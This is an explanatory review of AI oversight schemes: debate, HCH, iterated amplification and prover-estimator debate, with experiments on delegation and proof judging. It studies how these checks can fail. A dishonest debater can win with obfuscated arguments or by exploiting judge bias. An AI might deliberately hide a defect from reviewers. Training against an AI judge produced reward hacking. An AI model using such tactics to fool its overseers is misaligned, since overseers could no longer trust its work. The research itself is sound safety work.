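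A human judge may also not know what the disputed step means. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debate narrows to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either might still see that the conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. If the proof were formal, a program such as Lean could judge the step, but it could also check the whole proof without a debate. Debate is more useful for arguments that nobody has formalised, but those are also the arguments most likely to mislead a judge.

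Some evidence suggests that human judges are less capable than they appeared in earlier experiments. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed experiments on simple oversight methods and found that the good results were probably due in part to people knowing things that the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

Mistakes by the judge can also multiply during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), studies debaters who must learn from verdicts what the judge accepts. They point out that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. For any constant d above 1, they construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of d × k if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels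 add only slightly more than k mistakes over a long run. With d = 10, wrong verdicts in 1% of debates could lead to wrong answers in roughly 10%.

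## Following an explanation compared with deriving the result by delegation

The honest debater in the previous section already has a proof to defend, but in HCH the people in the tree must work one out themselves, each with only a little time.

### HCH and iterated amplification

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Each copy of Hugh can therefore consult further copies. For the consultation to end, Hugh has to answer easy questions himself and pass on only questions smaller than the one he received.

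If someone asks Hugh for 987 × 123, he could ask three copies of himself for 987 × 100, 987 × 20 and 987 × 3, and add up their answers: 98,700 + 19,740 + 2,961 = 121,401. One commenter on the post describes how Hugh might prove a conjecture. He sees that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for a proof of each. The copy working on A may ask for proofs of three smaller lemmas, and so on. Copies on different branches don't see each other's work, so they could prove the same lemma thousands of times.

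Another commenter asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree would have about 1.1 billion people, working a total of three million years. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity, at least if their messages could point to other copies, but added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

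Nobody can run such a tree, so *iterated amplification* trains an AI model to approximate it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop:

1. A person receives a question, puts subquestions to copies of the model and combines their answers.
2. The model learns to predict the combined answer.
3. The person repeats this with the improved model, which can now handle harder subquestions.

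At first the model is useless and learns to answer only questions the person can answer alone. If all goes well, it eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of that person.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up when 64 items are shuffled the same way for many rounds. To find its place after 20 rounds, one can first find its place after 10, then find where an item in that place ends up after 10 more. The model needed about 7,000 demonstrations of how to split these questions. Learning such tasks from correct answers alone took tens of millions of examples.

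However, a hand-written program chose the subquestions, so the experiments don't show that people can find good ones for real problems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this but think people probably can, because the copies only have to help a little and can work one after another.

### Debate as HCH with the best questions

Amplification and debate both break a question into a tree of smaller ones, and a debate follows a single path down that tree. The researcher Beth Barnes began her explanation of debate on the podcast AXRP (2021) with the tree in amplification. A natural conclusion is that both schemes assume hard questions can be broken into easy ones.

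In a series of posts comparing HCH and debate, Rafael Harth argues that the two depend on different assumptions because different parties choose the subquestions. The person choosing them in HCH doesn't know the answer yet, like a student facing an exercise, whereas the debater choosing them does, like a professor presenting a solution. Harth summarizes ideal debate as HCH plus an *oracle*, an imagined source that supplies the best way to break up any question.

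The oracle would hardly matter for computing 987 × 123. It would matter much more for proving that there are infinitely many primes, since people who haven't seen Euclid's proof may never think to ask whether any finite list of primes can be used to construct a new one.

Harth gives every statement s a difficulty d(s) for a particular person, scaled so that the person can verify s directly if d(s) is at most 1. An *explanation* of s is a list of statements, one of which says that the others imply s, so anyone who rejects s must reject something in the list. In an ideal debate, Alice gives an answer and explains it, Bob picks one statement from the explanation, Alice explains that one, and so on until she stops. The judge has to verify only the last statement Bob picked.

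Alice's explanations for every choice Bob could make form a tree. Bob heads for the hardest statement where the debate can end, so Alice picks the tree in which that statement is as easy as possible. Ideal debate can handle the question if

the smallest value, over all of Alice's trees, of the largest d(final statement) Bob can reach

is at most 1. Harth compares this with a set of statements built up in layers:

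- D(0) contains every statement with difficulty at most 1.
- D(1) also contains every statement with an explanation made up entirely of statements in D(0).
- D(2) also contains every statement with an explanation made up entirely of statements in D(1), and so on.

The theorem is that ideal debate can handle a question exactly when its correct answer is in one of these layers. An answer in D(3), for example, has an explanation whose statements are all in D(2). If Alice already has a suitable tree for each of those statements, she can join the trees under the answer. Conversely, every statement where a suitable tree can end is in D(0), so the statements one step up are in D(1), and so on up to the answer.

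Every theorem with a formal proof passes this test if the judge can apply the rules of logic, since each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Ideal debate therefore covers all provable mathematics in principle, though the judge may understand almost nothing of the proof.

The theorem follows almost directly from the rules of the game, so its assumptions matter more than its proof. It assumes that Alice finds the best of all possible trees, that Bob finds the hardest part of that tree, and that words keep the same meaning throughout the debate. A weaker Alice may miss an explanation that the judge could have followed, and a weaker Bob may let through an answer whose hardest part nobody has examined.

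The theorem also leaves open whether a lying Alice can win, since it shows only that an honest one can. Harth argues separately that an explanation of a false statement must contain something false, so a perfect Bob can keep pointing to a falsehood until the debate ends. Alice then wins only if the judge accepts a false statement that looks simple and obviously true.

HCH has no matching theorem, because proving one would require a model of how people think of questions. Harth suggests a crude model in which a person can look only at a random sample of the possible explanations. If a statement has a million possible explanations, only one is easy enough, and the person has time for a hundred, the chance of finding it is 1 in 10,000. A perfect Alice always finds it. A large enough HCH tree could try all million, but Harth excludes brute force because no real system could imitate a tree of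 that size.

### A proof in seven claims

Harth illustrates debate with the textbook exercise of proving that no operator T on R^7 makes T^2 + T + I nilpotent. A vector in R^7 is a list of seven real numbers. An operator turns each vector into a vector in R^7 and preserves addition and scaling. T^2 means applying T twice, and I leaves every vector unchanged. An operator is *nilpotent* if applying it some number of times turns every vector into the zero vector.

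The proof can be split into seven claims:

1. There is a real number λ and a nonzero vector v with Tv = λv. (λ is called an *eigenvalue* of T.)
2. So (T^2 + T + I)v = (λ^2 + λ + 1)v.
3. λ^2 + λ + 1 = (λ + 1/2)^2 + 3/4.
4. This number, which we can call α, is therefore positive.
5. Applying T^2 + T + I to v k times gives α^k v.
6. α^k v is never the zero vector, however large k is.
7. So T^2 + T + I is not nilpotent.

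| Claims | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | School algebra |
| 5 and 6 | The fact that operators respect scaling, and that powers of a positive number are never 0 |
| 1 | A theorem to look up: every operator on a real space of odd dimension has an eigenvalue |
| 2 and 7 | An explanation of "operator" and "nilpotent" |

If Bob disputes claim 3, the judge can settle it in a minute without knowing what a vector is. Alice can hide even more of the proof by combining claims 2 to 4 into the single claim that (T^2 + T + I)v = αv for some positive number α. The judge then sees where α comes from only if Bob asks.

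Suppose Alice makes the same claim about the plane, R^2, where it is false. If T rotates the plane by 120°, then v, Tv and T^2v are three arrows of equal length, 120° apart. They add up to zero, so T^2 + T + I sends every vector to zero. Alice's argument fails only at claim 1, so Bob points to that claim and offers the rotation as a counterexample. A judge who has never studied linear algebra can turn a sheet of paper by 120° and see that no arrow drawn from the centre stays on its original line.

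A judge who knows too little can still miss mistakes. One claim in Harth's own list is that the vector αv is greater than 0, which has no standard meaning for a list of seven numbers. The proof needs αv to be nonzero. The slip is harmless, but a judge who knows only school algebra would probably not notice it.

A person in an HCH tree who is new to the subject would probably start by asking what "nilpotent" means. The answer would give them no reason to ask about eigenvalues. The number 7 could even mislead them, because all that matters is that it is odd. They might write T as a grid of 49 unknown numbers and spend the rest of the hour on that.

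### Why deriving may scale worse

Harth compares a person at the top of an HCH tree, who has an hour, with someone who can think about the same problem for a century. Both break the problem into smaller ones, but the second person can alternate between posing subproblems and solving them millions of times. This is a big advantage if good questions depend on earlier answers. A chess player may have to study several lines before realising that one bishop is the real danger and asking how to deal with it.

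In Harth's model, a problem is solved once progress reaches its difficulty, and each answer adds a fraction c of the progress so far. Starting from 1, progress after t questions is

(1 + c)^t

If c is 0.1 and the person in the tree has time for 30 questions, progress reaches 1.1^30, or about 17. Suppose the person with a century gets only a thousandth as much from each question, because they spend ten seconds on it instead of consulting a whole subtree. They need about 28,600 questions, or 80 hours, to reach 17. After a million questions they reach about 10^43. The person in the tree never gets past 17, even if every answer from below is perfect, so the tree fails on any problem harder than that.

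Harth chose this model over one in which each answer covers a fixed fraction of the problem's *difficulty*. Under the alternative, every problem would take the same number of questions, and HCH would have no trouble. That seems clearly wrong, because learning what "nilpotent" means is a small step towards solving the exercise, while learning a basic fact about primes is almost no progress towards Goldbach's conjecture.

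It is also hard to believe that c is constant, and Harth admits that real progress is uneven. Huang spent years on the sensitivity conjecture and made little progress until he realised that he could give some edges minus signs. If many problems are like this, extra questions help less than the formula implies, even for someone with a century to think.

The model also leaves out passing on unfinished work. Suppose that after 30 questions, the person writes down everything they have learned and asks a copy to continue. Ten people in a row could ask 300 questions in total, and 1.1^300 is about 2.6 trillion. Writing things down always loses something, but progress keeps growing as long as each handover preserves more than 1/17 of it, or about 6%. So unless there is a limit on what text can carry, the formula gives no reason for HCH to fall behind.

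Harth thinks text is a serious limit, partly because copies can send each other results but not a skill that takes thousands of hours of practice. A copy may also leave out a side result that was more important than the answer. The top person could ask for help choosing the next question, but would have to describe everything learned so far, and finding the best question may be about as hard as solving the problem. Long handovers also conflict with the scheme's aim of using mostly independent questions. If the notes keep getting longer, reading them eventually takes the whole hour.

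Debate avoids most of this because the debaters do all the asking and solving before they explain anything. The judge can't learn major new skills during a debate either, but Harth thinks that following arguments takes only a limited set of skills, and cites formal logic as evidence. This is convincing for checking single steps but less so for understanding, since even a five-word definition like the one in Boolos's proof can take a newcomer hours to absorb.

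### The Ramanujan objection

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story in which the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was given a puzzle. A street has houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan immediately answered with a continued fraction that gives the solution for every such street, and said that it had simply come to his mind.

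The answer is x = 204 and n = 288, and anyone can check that both sides add up to 20,706. An HCH tree could also find this answer easily, because the condition simplifies to x^2 = n(n + 1)/2 and 451 copies could each test one value of n. It is much less clear how the copies would come up with the continued fraction.

The post accepts that explicit reasoning in words can verify Ramanujan's results but doubts that it can reproduce the intuitions behind them. This matters because HCH is supposed to know everything that the AI it supervises knows. If an AI theorem prover thought like Ramanujan, the people in the tree might have to work out why it believed a formula.

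A commenter suspects that the people in HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, and that this work could grow faster than any polynomial in the prover's own work. They might first need a new theory of how a reasoner can make good guesses about unproved statements. No theorem supports this guess about one way HCH might work. If the prover can supply a proof, people can check the formula without knowing where it came from, so the objection is strongest for conclusions the prover reaches but can't prove. Another commenter suggests distrusting any computation that HCH can't understand within its budget. That would be safer, but people would lose any correct results the AI had reached through those computations.

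Harth replies in *Intuition* that all thinking resembles Ramanujan's. People catch a ball without knowing how their brain calculates where it will land, and they call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards. Ramanujan's brain could do in one such hidden step what would take others a month, if they could do it at all.

This makes Ramanujan less mysterious but doesn't help HCH. People develop new abilities of this kind through long experience, which nobody in the tree has time for. Starting with an expert helps, but the tree can't add much to what that expert can already do.

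### Delegation in practice

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model split questions into subtasks and sent some of them to people, and GPT-5-mini combined the answers. On 12 hard science questions, delegation lowered accuracy by 41.7 percentage points, and only one answer was right. The question answered correctly was about a chemical synthesis whose steps already formed natural subtasks. In some other cases, the model confidently answered every subtask without asking anyone, and the combined answer was wrong.

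*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that delegation did help on factual and reading questions that were easy to split, but that nobody knows in general which tasks can be split usefully. Twelve questions are too few to show much, but bad splits are the kind of failure Harth's argument predicts. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes training AI agents to delegate to copies of themselves, mostly on tasks whose parts were smaller versions of the whole, as with the repeated shuffle.

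Teams of AI agents derived hard theorems in 2026, although research mathematics rarely splits so neatly. The largest such team produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but smaller teams have left clearer records of how they divided the work. *Danus* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) describes a system in which a main agent plans and three to nine workers each try to prove one claim at a time. A separate agent checks every proof. Claims that pass become "facts" in a shared graph, which also records how they depend on one another. The workers communicate in ordinary mathematical prose and look up only the facts they need.

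Danus solved six research problems, some with hints from mathematicians. GPT-5.5 Pro made no meaningful progress on any of them when used alone through its web interface. On one problem, about combinatorial structures called matroids, an earlier system with the same kind of worker and the same checker, but no team, failed in all three attempts. Danus solved it in about five days. Dividing the work must therefore have helped, though the team also used more computing power and could consult GPT-5.5 Pro on strategy.

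The records also show how much of what the agents proved was unnecessary for the final proof. In his notes, Liu gives the figure of 499 for the matroid problem and describes Pharos, a successor to Danus built for stronger models.

| Problem | System | Facts proved | Facts in final proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent classes of matroids | Danus | 3,157 | 499 |
| Index of threefold foliations | Danus | 784 | 77 |
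| Weighted homogeneous singularities | Danus | 687 | about 10 |
| Growth of the Matryoshka numbers | Danus | 100 | 37 |
| New proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | Pharos | 273 | 4 |

The agents proved between about 3 and 70 times as many facts as a reader of the final proof needs. The real gap is larger, because these counts leave out failed attempts. On another problem, about curves in foliations, Danus recorded 239 failed paths and 63 proved facts. But five problems with no common measure of difficulty can't show whether the gap grows as problems get harder.

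Danus also got stuck because it lacked the right idea. It split the foliations problem into five cases without help and solved the three that experts considered harder, using a method they hadn't expected. It then stalled on the other two, for which people already had a clear approach, until an expert suggested that approach. This hint played the same role as Harth's oracle. Pharos, by contrast, found its proof in 20 hours without hints and in just under 12 with them, so the hints made it less than twice as fast.

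These results are evidence against the strongest version of Harth's worry about text. Agents that share only written statements can build arguments up to 54 facts deep. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, since a precise theorem loses little when one agent passes it to another. Even so, joining the facts together into a paper could introduce errors. In one draft, Danus stated a key lemma incorrectly although the facts behind it were sound.

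They are not a clean test of HCH, though, because the agents are much less restricted than the people in the tree:

- They already know a great deal of advanced mathematics, and they can search the literature.
- The main agent keeps going for days and revises its plan every one or two hours, so the team can switch between asking and solving as often as it needs to.
- Any worker can use what any other has proved, whereas in basic HCH answers only travel up the tree.

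Stronger models have also led designers to divide the work into larger pieces. A Danus worker spent around ten minutes on each fact, but a Pharos worker spends one to two hours on a harder one. Much of the thinking therefore happens inside a single agent and isn't broken into steps that a person with little time could do.

Harth proposed a test much closer to HCH. People new to a subject, each working for at most 30 minutes, would together have to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook. Harth was 85% confident that Ought, an organisation that studied this kind of delegation, would not manage it. Today's AI models can't easily replace the people in this test, because they have already learned what is in the textbook.

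## Arguments whose errors are hard to locate

In an ideal debate, Bob can always point to something false in Alice's argument if her conclusion is false. When researchers at OpenAI had people play the game, honest debaters sometimes knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

### Debates about physics

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments from late 2019. Two people who understood a physics question argued for different answers in front of a judge who didn't understand it. One told the truth, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts? (It stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that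 much water, and the air weighs almost nothing.)

The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject. They also used words in two senses, so "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone in one claim and the ice plus its air bubble in the next.

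New rules fixed much of this. Debaters had to state a few short claims, and each round dealt with a single disputed claim from the round before. A debater could also question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who didn't know what had happened since. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds could stand in for the copy. The researchers also screened the judges, accepting people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

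Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report that a dishonest debater could still often construct an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument whose fatal error neither debater could locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples but no win rates. Barnes later said on AXRP that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, and that other people shouldn't necessarily regard the finding as established.

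### Knowing that an argument is wrong

An expert may reject a conclusion for reasons unrelated to the argument for it. A physicist might see from conservation of energy that a train can't speed up, and still not know which of the argument's thirty claims about forces is false.

An example adapted from Barnes and Christiano shows how hard it can be to find the false claim. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is composite without finding the factors, much as Lucas did for 2^67 − 1. Suppose Alice says that it is prime, for two reasons:

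1. No prime up to X divides it.
2. No prime between X and its square root divides it.

She chooses X so that the two claims are equally likely to be the false one. Bob knows that one of them is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range and would find a factor after about a thousand steps.

Bob can give an argument that includes a proof that the quick test is reliable. But Alice can reply that his proof must contain a mistake and that she can't find it either. Barnes and Christiano don't think this reply would work, because a judge could learn that finding a mistake in Bob's proof would be much easier than factoring the number. In the physics debates, they saw no such easy way to tell the two sides apart.

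The judge therefore has no good rule. Accepting every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw would let obfuscated arguments through, and rejecting every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw would exclude many honest ones. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence.

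### One false step in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim. Take "1 + 1 = 3" and a question that nobody can settle, such as whether the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1. Alice makes two claims:

1. If the digit is 1, then 1 + 1 = 3.
2. If claim 1 is true, then 1 + 1 = 3.

Suppose a digit is either 0 or 1, but nobody knows which. Claim 1 is "if the digit is 1, then 1 + 1 = 3", and claim 2 is "if the digit is 0, then 1 + 1 = 3". Together they imply that 1 + 1 = 3. An "if P then Q" statement is false only when P is true and Q is false, so claim 1 is false if the digit is 1 and claim 2 is false if it is 0. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but nobody knows which one.

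Alice can defend each of these claims the same way, using a new digit each time. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, so a claim picked at random has a 99.9% chance of being true. This version wouldn't fool anyone, but a skilled debater would choose claims about the topic that an honest person could plausibly make.

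Now suppose a judge thinks that an argument of this size is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim. The judge inspects n claims at random and finds that all of them are true. A bad argument would pass this inspection with probability 1 − n/1024, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the argument is sound is

1 / (2 − n/1024)

The last column of the table shows how much more the judge would learn if a bad argument had to contain 100 false claims.

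| Claims inspected, all true | Probability of a sound argument (one false claim if bad) | Probability of a sound argument (100 false claims if bad) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 50.5% | 89% |
| 100 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 512 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 1,014 | 99% | 100% |

This assumes the judge never makes a mistake. A judge who is wrong about one claim in a hundred would reject about ten of the true claims, and couldn't pick out the false one even after reading all 1,024.

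Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or so robust that overturning it would take many flaws. If the players can do only a polynomial amount of work, debate can settle at most the problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins, instead of everything in PSPACE. HCH has a similar weakness, because someone may split a question into parts that nobody in the tree knows how to answer.

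### Why formal proofs are different

Alice couldn't use her recipe in Lean, because a formal proof has to derive every claim from the axioms and one of her two claims is always false. She could go on splitting claims forever without reaching a proof of both. Lean also checks every line, so it doesn't depend on random samples or on Bob.

An informal proof relies on steps that readers accept because they look right, and experts can miss a mistake in one of these steps for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the error until Percy Heawood did in 1890. The theorem is true, so nobody could have found the flaw by looking for a map that needs five colours.

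Still, an honest opponent has more ways to challenge a suspicious lemma than a vague claim in physics. Bob can test the lemma on small cases, or insist that Alice formalise it. Barnes and colleagues were already "fairly confident" in *Writeup* that debate would work for formal mathematics, and they chose physics questions partly to study less precise reasoning.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*. In the example above, the debate would go like this:

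1. Bob estimates the probability that Alice's main claim is true. For 1 + 1 = 3 he says 0.
2. Alice splits it into her two subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of answers. He says there is a 50% chance that only claim 1 is true and a 50% chance that only claim 2 is.
4. Alice picks one of the subclaims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
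5. They repeat the process with that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges the claim they have reached.

Alice gains points if she correctly predicts how Bob's estimate will differ from his next estimates or from the final judgement, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong. Suppose she picks claim 1, which Bob thinks has a 50% chance of being true, and splits it again. Bob says there is a 50% chance that both parts are true, matching his earlier estimate. After ten rounds, he gives the final claim a 99.9% chance of being true. He will occasionally be badly wrong, but Alice can't predict when, so on average she gains nothing. If Bob had to choose the claims himself, as in ordinary debate, he would have to guess correctly ten times in a row to reach the false one.

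Honest arguments have to meet a condition called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε can change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most do. Overturning it takes a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. (This is a fractional version of block sensitivity, the quantity that Huang's theorem bounds.)

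If Alice answers honestly, can settle all her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, she earns on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

over d rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. If she answers correctly only 70% of the time, a good enough Bob can hold her to about 70% of that amount. She therefore does best by telling the truth.

The proof constructs this Bob by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations. Whenever Alice could use some test to tell his estimates from the truth, the proof corrects the estimates to remove that advantage, and after a limited number of corrections no such test remains. Nobody can carry out the construction in practice, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find one. Bob's work in the proof also grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, so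 this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

A mathematical proof in which all q steps are necessary is about as unstable as an argument can be. Changing one randomly chosen step always breaks the proof, though each step has only a 1/q chance of being changed, so ρ equals q. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, there are 100,000 final claims. Getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^5 debates. That is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, but 100,000 for the proof, where ρ is 10, which is no better than checking final claims at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using their protocol for less precise ones.

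### Criticisms and tests

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision fixed by redefining stability. Other objections concern what the theorem assumes. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the scheme, Barnes wrote that the technical work had impressed her but did not solve the examples in her original post. She had wanted a way to tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones, but Bob can defeat an unstable argument even if it is sound. She also pointed out that stability excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct, which is true of both the 2025 definition she was discussing and the new one.

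Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two need similar knowledge and ability, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. Charlie Steiner raised the concern that Alice could exploit predictable human bias by steering the debate towards claims that people misjudge. Irving agreed that systematic bias could make the result unsafe even if people checked every branch.

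The protocol has had little testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play both roles on questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In one debate, the subclaims drifted from the original claim and the estimator assigned probabilities near 50% throughout. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, rather than just to the size of the models. But they used shallow debates and never tested hidden flaws, and the models barely learned the game, so the results are weak evidence about whether the protocol would stop obfuscation.

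Ordinary debate has done better in at least one experiment on mathematics problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained a single model to score well with an AI judge. Its scores kept rising while its real accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a model on open problems wouldn't have.

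### Is judging easier than producing?

The researcher John Wentworth thinks that much of his disagreement with Christiano stems from different views about how easy it is to check work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that Christiano considers checking solutions easy in general. If checking is easy, people can delegate work they couldn't do themselves, including research on making AI safe, and then check the results. Debate, which Christiano helped to devise, relies on the same idea.

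Wentworth disagrees because of his experience with ordinary purchases. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults. He expects the same when people delegate safety research to AI, since they often don't know what they want or what to pay attention to. His reaction to HCH is to "run away screaming", because it repeats the problem at every level.

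One commenter replied that a buyer only needs a better result than they could get by doing the work themselves. A refrigerator with hidden faults is still far better than one most people could build, and people gain enormously by relying on one another's work. Wentworth's examples show that buyers miss many defects, but they don't show that checking a refrigerator is harder than making one. In AI safety research, though, a single missed defect could be disastrous, and an AI system might hide it deliberately.

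In one example from the comments, 100 workers each make a part of a product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, a worker who made one connector can't tell whether that connector was the cause. This is a physical analogue of an obfuscated argument. Another commenter noted that checking work can be harder than producing it, since a programmer can write code using only methods they understand, but someone else's code may contain anything.

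Christiano's published views are more qualified than Wentworth's guess suggests. In 2020 he and Barnes wrote that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify.

### Is mathematics a favourable case?

Mathematics is unusual in that people can state precisely what counts as a proof, and a program can test for it. One reply to Wentworth's post points out that nobody can write such a test for which refrigerator best serves a buyer's long-term values. Even a formal proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help much, because the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions described those values correctly.

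One false step can ruin a proof, so checking only a sample of the steps is unreliable in mathematics. A machine can check every step of a formal proof, but people who check less precise work may have to rely on independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but they don't know how often people can find such evidence or recognise that it is independent. Success with formal proofs is therefore weak evidence that people could supervise AI systems in medicine or politics.

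Mathematicians also make judgements that no proof checker can confirm, such as whether a definition is useful or a research direction is promising. They have to judge an AI model's advice on these questions largely by its results.

### Explaining what a model does

A model may also have learned things for which it has no argument. Barnes's example on AXRP was a rule of thumb that a model adopted because it worked throughout training. To justify the rule in a debate, the model would have to provide a record of how well it worked on each part of the training data, which the model probably no longer has.

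The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has studied whether researchers could instead find explanations inside the model. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. The prediction may be based on a person standing in front of the camera or on someone tampering with it. An explanation would have to distinguish these cases. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* centers on the conjecture that finding such explanations takes no more work than finding and running the model.

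Explanations are not always smaller than the models they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a rule that takes about 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the game might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. If explanations were always smaller, a program training a model with 175 billion parameters could at the same time search for an explanation with at most that many parameters.

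Even then, the explanation may be easy to find. *Gliders* are small patterns that travel across the grid and can link events in distant places. They have a large effect only if the grid is big enough for them to appear often by chance. So a program that uses as much computation to search random patterns as the model uses to simulate them should also find gliders.

ARC also considers the more basic question of whether a program can efficiently learn to tell apart two causes of the same behaviour. A simple test for primes shows the difficulty. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n always leaves remainder 1. But 341 also passes this test, although it equals 11 × 31. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2^10 by 341 leaves remainder 1, and so does dividing 2^340, which is (2^10)^34. In one project, ARC tried to find out whether a program could automatically turn a test for such "probable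 primes" into one that distinguishes primes from composites that pass the first test.

ARC had no strong argument for either conjecture in the worst case, and no convincing counterexample. Its goal is less ambitious than human understanding. An explanation with 175 billion parameters might let a program detect tampering with the camera, but no person could read it.

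## How well people and AI models judge written proofs

Debate and the other schemes for checking long arguments assume that somebody can tell whether a single step is valid. Researchers in mathematics education have tested people on this with proofs a few lines long, and in 2026 several groups tested AI models on longer ones.

### Students and mathematicians

In 2005 Lara Alcock and Keith Weber gave 13 undergraduates a short argument that √n grows without limit as n grows. In the argument, √n is less than √(n + 1) for every n, so the sequence always increases and must therefore grow without limit. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the numbers 1 − 1/n also keep increasing and never reach 1.

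Six of the students rejected the argument, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. When Alcock and Weber then asked whether the last line followed from the earlier ones, ten rejected it. Every line of the argument is true, so checking each line separately doesn't reveal the error. The reader has to supply the missing reason for the last line, "every increasing sequence grows without limit", and notice that it is false.

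Experienced readers seem to look for these missing reasons. In 2012 Matthew Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 18 undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged six short arguments. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, while the students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians also disagreed with one another about whether some of the arguments were valid.

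Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock followed this up in 2013 with 109 research mathematicians and one argument from first-year calculus. It derives the integral of 1/x from the rule for other powers. If k is not −1, one integral of x^k is

(x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1)

As k approaches −1, the formula approaches log x, the correct integral of 1/x. For example, at x = 2 and k = −0.99 it gives 0.696, and log 2 is 0.693. But the argument includes no justification for assuming that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit.

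About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument as valid. Pure mathematicians were more likely to reject it than applied mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds after seeing an objection others had raised.

They probably disagreed about how much a proof may leave out rather than about the mathematics, since the missing step is true and a textbook theorem justifies it. One example can't show how often experts disagree in general, but it does show that "valid" has no single agreed meaning, even for a very short proof.

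### AI models as graders

QEDBench is a set of 272 proof problems at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five AI models attempt the problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts with PhD-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

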